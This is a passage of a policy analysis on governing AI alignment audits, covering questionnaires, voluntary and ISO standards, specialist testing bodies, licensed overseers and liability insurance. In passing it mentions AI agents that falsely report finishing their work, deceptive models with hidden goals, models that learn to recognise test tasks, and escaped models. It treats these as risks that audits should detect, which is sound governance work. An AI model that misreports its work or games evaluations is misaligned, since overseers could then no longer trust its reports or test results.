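If researchers developed a good test for agents that lie about finishing their work, spreading it themselves would mean persuading suppliers one at a time, training auditors and finding somewhere to publish the results. The alliance could instead add one question to the 320 in its AI questionnaire, and every supplier that completed the new version would have to answer it. A supplier could still answer yes after a careless test, so the question would need proper instructions for auditors, but writing those is much less work than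 building a new certification scheme.

Security lists can also introduce alignment to people who weren't looking for it. A bank's security chief who opens OWASP's list of risks for AI agents to read about stolen credentials will also find an entry on rogue agents. There is no evidence yet on how often this leads anyone to pay for an alignment test.

Some people who worry about alignment want it addressed alongside security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of both safety and security practices at the leading AI companies. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI.

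In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic also wants evaluators to see its most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and to be free to publish their disagreements. Security auditors are used to handling confidential material, so they could help run such a system even if others designed the loss-of-control tests.

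A combined audit of "safety and security" benefits alignment work only if it keeps a substantial alignment part. It could easily become a security audit with a brief section on safety, because the security questions already have agreed answers. The audit's designers could guard against this by giving each part its own budget, specialists and conclusion, so that good password security can't make up for a missing test for deception.

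### Private consensus standards

Mueller and Yoo would leave most standard-writing to private bodies that are open to companies, academics and civil society. The government would punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard, prevent anticompetitive conduct and step in if private efforts failed. They argue only that this is better than the realistic alternatives. Regulators are slow and find it hard to hire experts, and European officials had to rework their draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

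The main objection is that companies can ignore a voluntary standard that costs them money. Gupta made this point in 2024, when AI companies were already inconsistent about their own policies. Meta had disclosed the data it used to train its first LLaMA model but not its second, and several image generators produced fake election pictures that their rules prohibited. Companies might also choose the standards body with the weakest requirements.

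Mueller and Yoo reply that companies will adopt demanding standards to avoid regulation, lawsuits and public anger. A court may treat compliance with a respected standard as evidence of reasonable care. A standards body could require agreement within each group of participants to stop companies from dominating it. Otherwise, if civil society made up 15% of the participants, the other 85% could declare a consensus over its objections.

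These rules are sensible, but the reply is weaker for alignment than for most subjects because the threat of regulation works only if companies believe it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping a self-regulatory approach to the largest AI developers. Even after Bhopal, when the chemical industry had good reason to fear regulation, members of its voluntary programme cut their emissions no faster than other companies.

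Competition between standards is also less helpful here. Mueller and Yoo point out that Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks because it had better range and speed. Users could notice that for themselves, but a hospital can't easily tell which of two standards is better at catching deceptive models, so it may prefer the cheaper or more familiar one.

The history of internet standards offers a lesson for alignment. In the 1980s, ISO planned an elaborate set of network standards before engineers had tried enough of it in practice. The rival Internet Engineering Task Force approved standards only after seeing working versions, and its standards won. By that rule, nobody should certify a model as free of hidden goals until researchers have a working test for them.

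### Settled issues for standards bodies, new ones for specialists

Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing standard-setting by how well people understand a problem. Formal bodies such as ISO would handle well-established matters, mostly how companies should organise and manage their work. Specialist groups, such as the government AI institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons, would write detailed specifications for testing the newest models. An ISO standard normally takes 18 to 36 months to develop, by which time a detailed test for a particular model may be useless.

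For example, an ISO standard could require companies to test whether their agents report their own work truthfully. A government institute would specify the tasks, the number of trials and the scoring method. If new models learned to recognise the tasks, the institute could replace those tasks within weeks without revising the ISO standard.

One objection is that more bodies would mean more confusion. Companies could choose the easiest specification, and interviewees already felt overwhelmed by the number of documents. Alignment is particularly at risk because so little of it is settled. Nearly all of it would go to the specialists, while the certificates that buyers ask for would cover the rest.

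Roberts and Ziosi propose reducing the confusion through closer relationships between the two kinds of body, with the specialists informally filling in the technical details of the formal standards. A stricter arrangement could go further by having the ISO standard name the specification that counts. Companies could not then choose an easier one, and buyers who required the certificate would also be requiring the specialist's test. MLCommons already has an official link to ISO and IEC's AI committee, but the government institutes' links appear weak. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) calls for the science of evaluation to advance in parallel with longer-term standards.

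This is probably the best fit for the current state of alignment research, although the Oxford interviews were about fairness in language models, and the paper warns against generalising from that case to all of AI. The partners would also need to be chosen carefully, because AI developers fund the Frontier Model Forum and a government can quickly change an institute's name and priorities. A standard that relied on one institute's tests would need a replacement ready in case the institute stopped writing them.

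### Licensed private overseers

Ball would give the government a stronger role. A public commission would license and audit several private overseers, each with its own technical standards. AI developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year and could withdraw their legal protection if they broke its rules. Competition should encourage the overseers to find better and cheaper methods, including using AI to write tests and monitor developers.

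LawAI objects that developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. An overseer that failed a large developer could lose that client to a more lenient competitor. Factory owners in Gujarat also chose their auditors, and many got false reports. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market has to protect firms that do the work properly from others that undercut them.

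Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent overseer's licence, and every developer the overseer had certified would then lose its legal protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid an overseer with careless clients. Ball also suggests making an overseer's staff sell their shares in AI companies, and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off its board.

Whether revocation would deter anyone depends on how likely it is. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a developer $2 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost it $50 million. The developer would gain from choosing the lenient overseer if the yearly chance of revocation was below 4%. A commission might hesitate to revoke, because one decision would remove protection from several large companies at once, including some that had done nothing wrong.

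It would also be hard to prove that an overseer had neglected alignment. The Washington Examiner article argues for private verifiers because adequate tests don't exist yet and someone has to develop them quickly. Without an agreed test, an overseer that missed a deceptive model could say that any competent organisation would have missed it. The commission would have a much stronger case against an overseer that had ignored a missing security update.

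LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by getting it wrong. This gives an insurer a better reason to be strict than an overseer has. But the insurer would still need a way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and its loss is capped at the policy limit. If a policy covers $1 billion and an escaped model does $20 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $19 billion.
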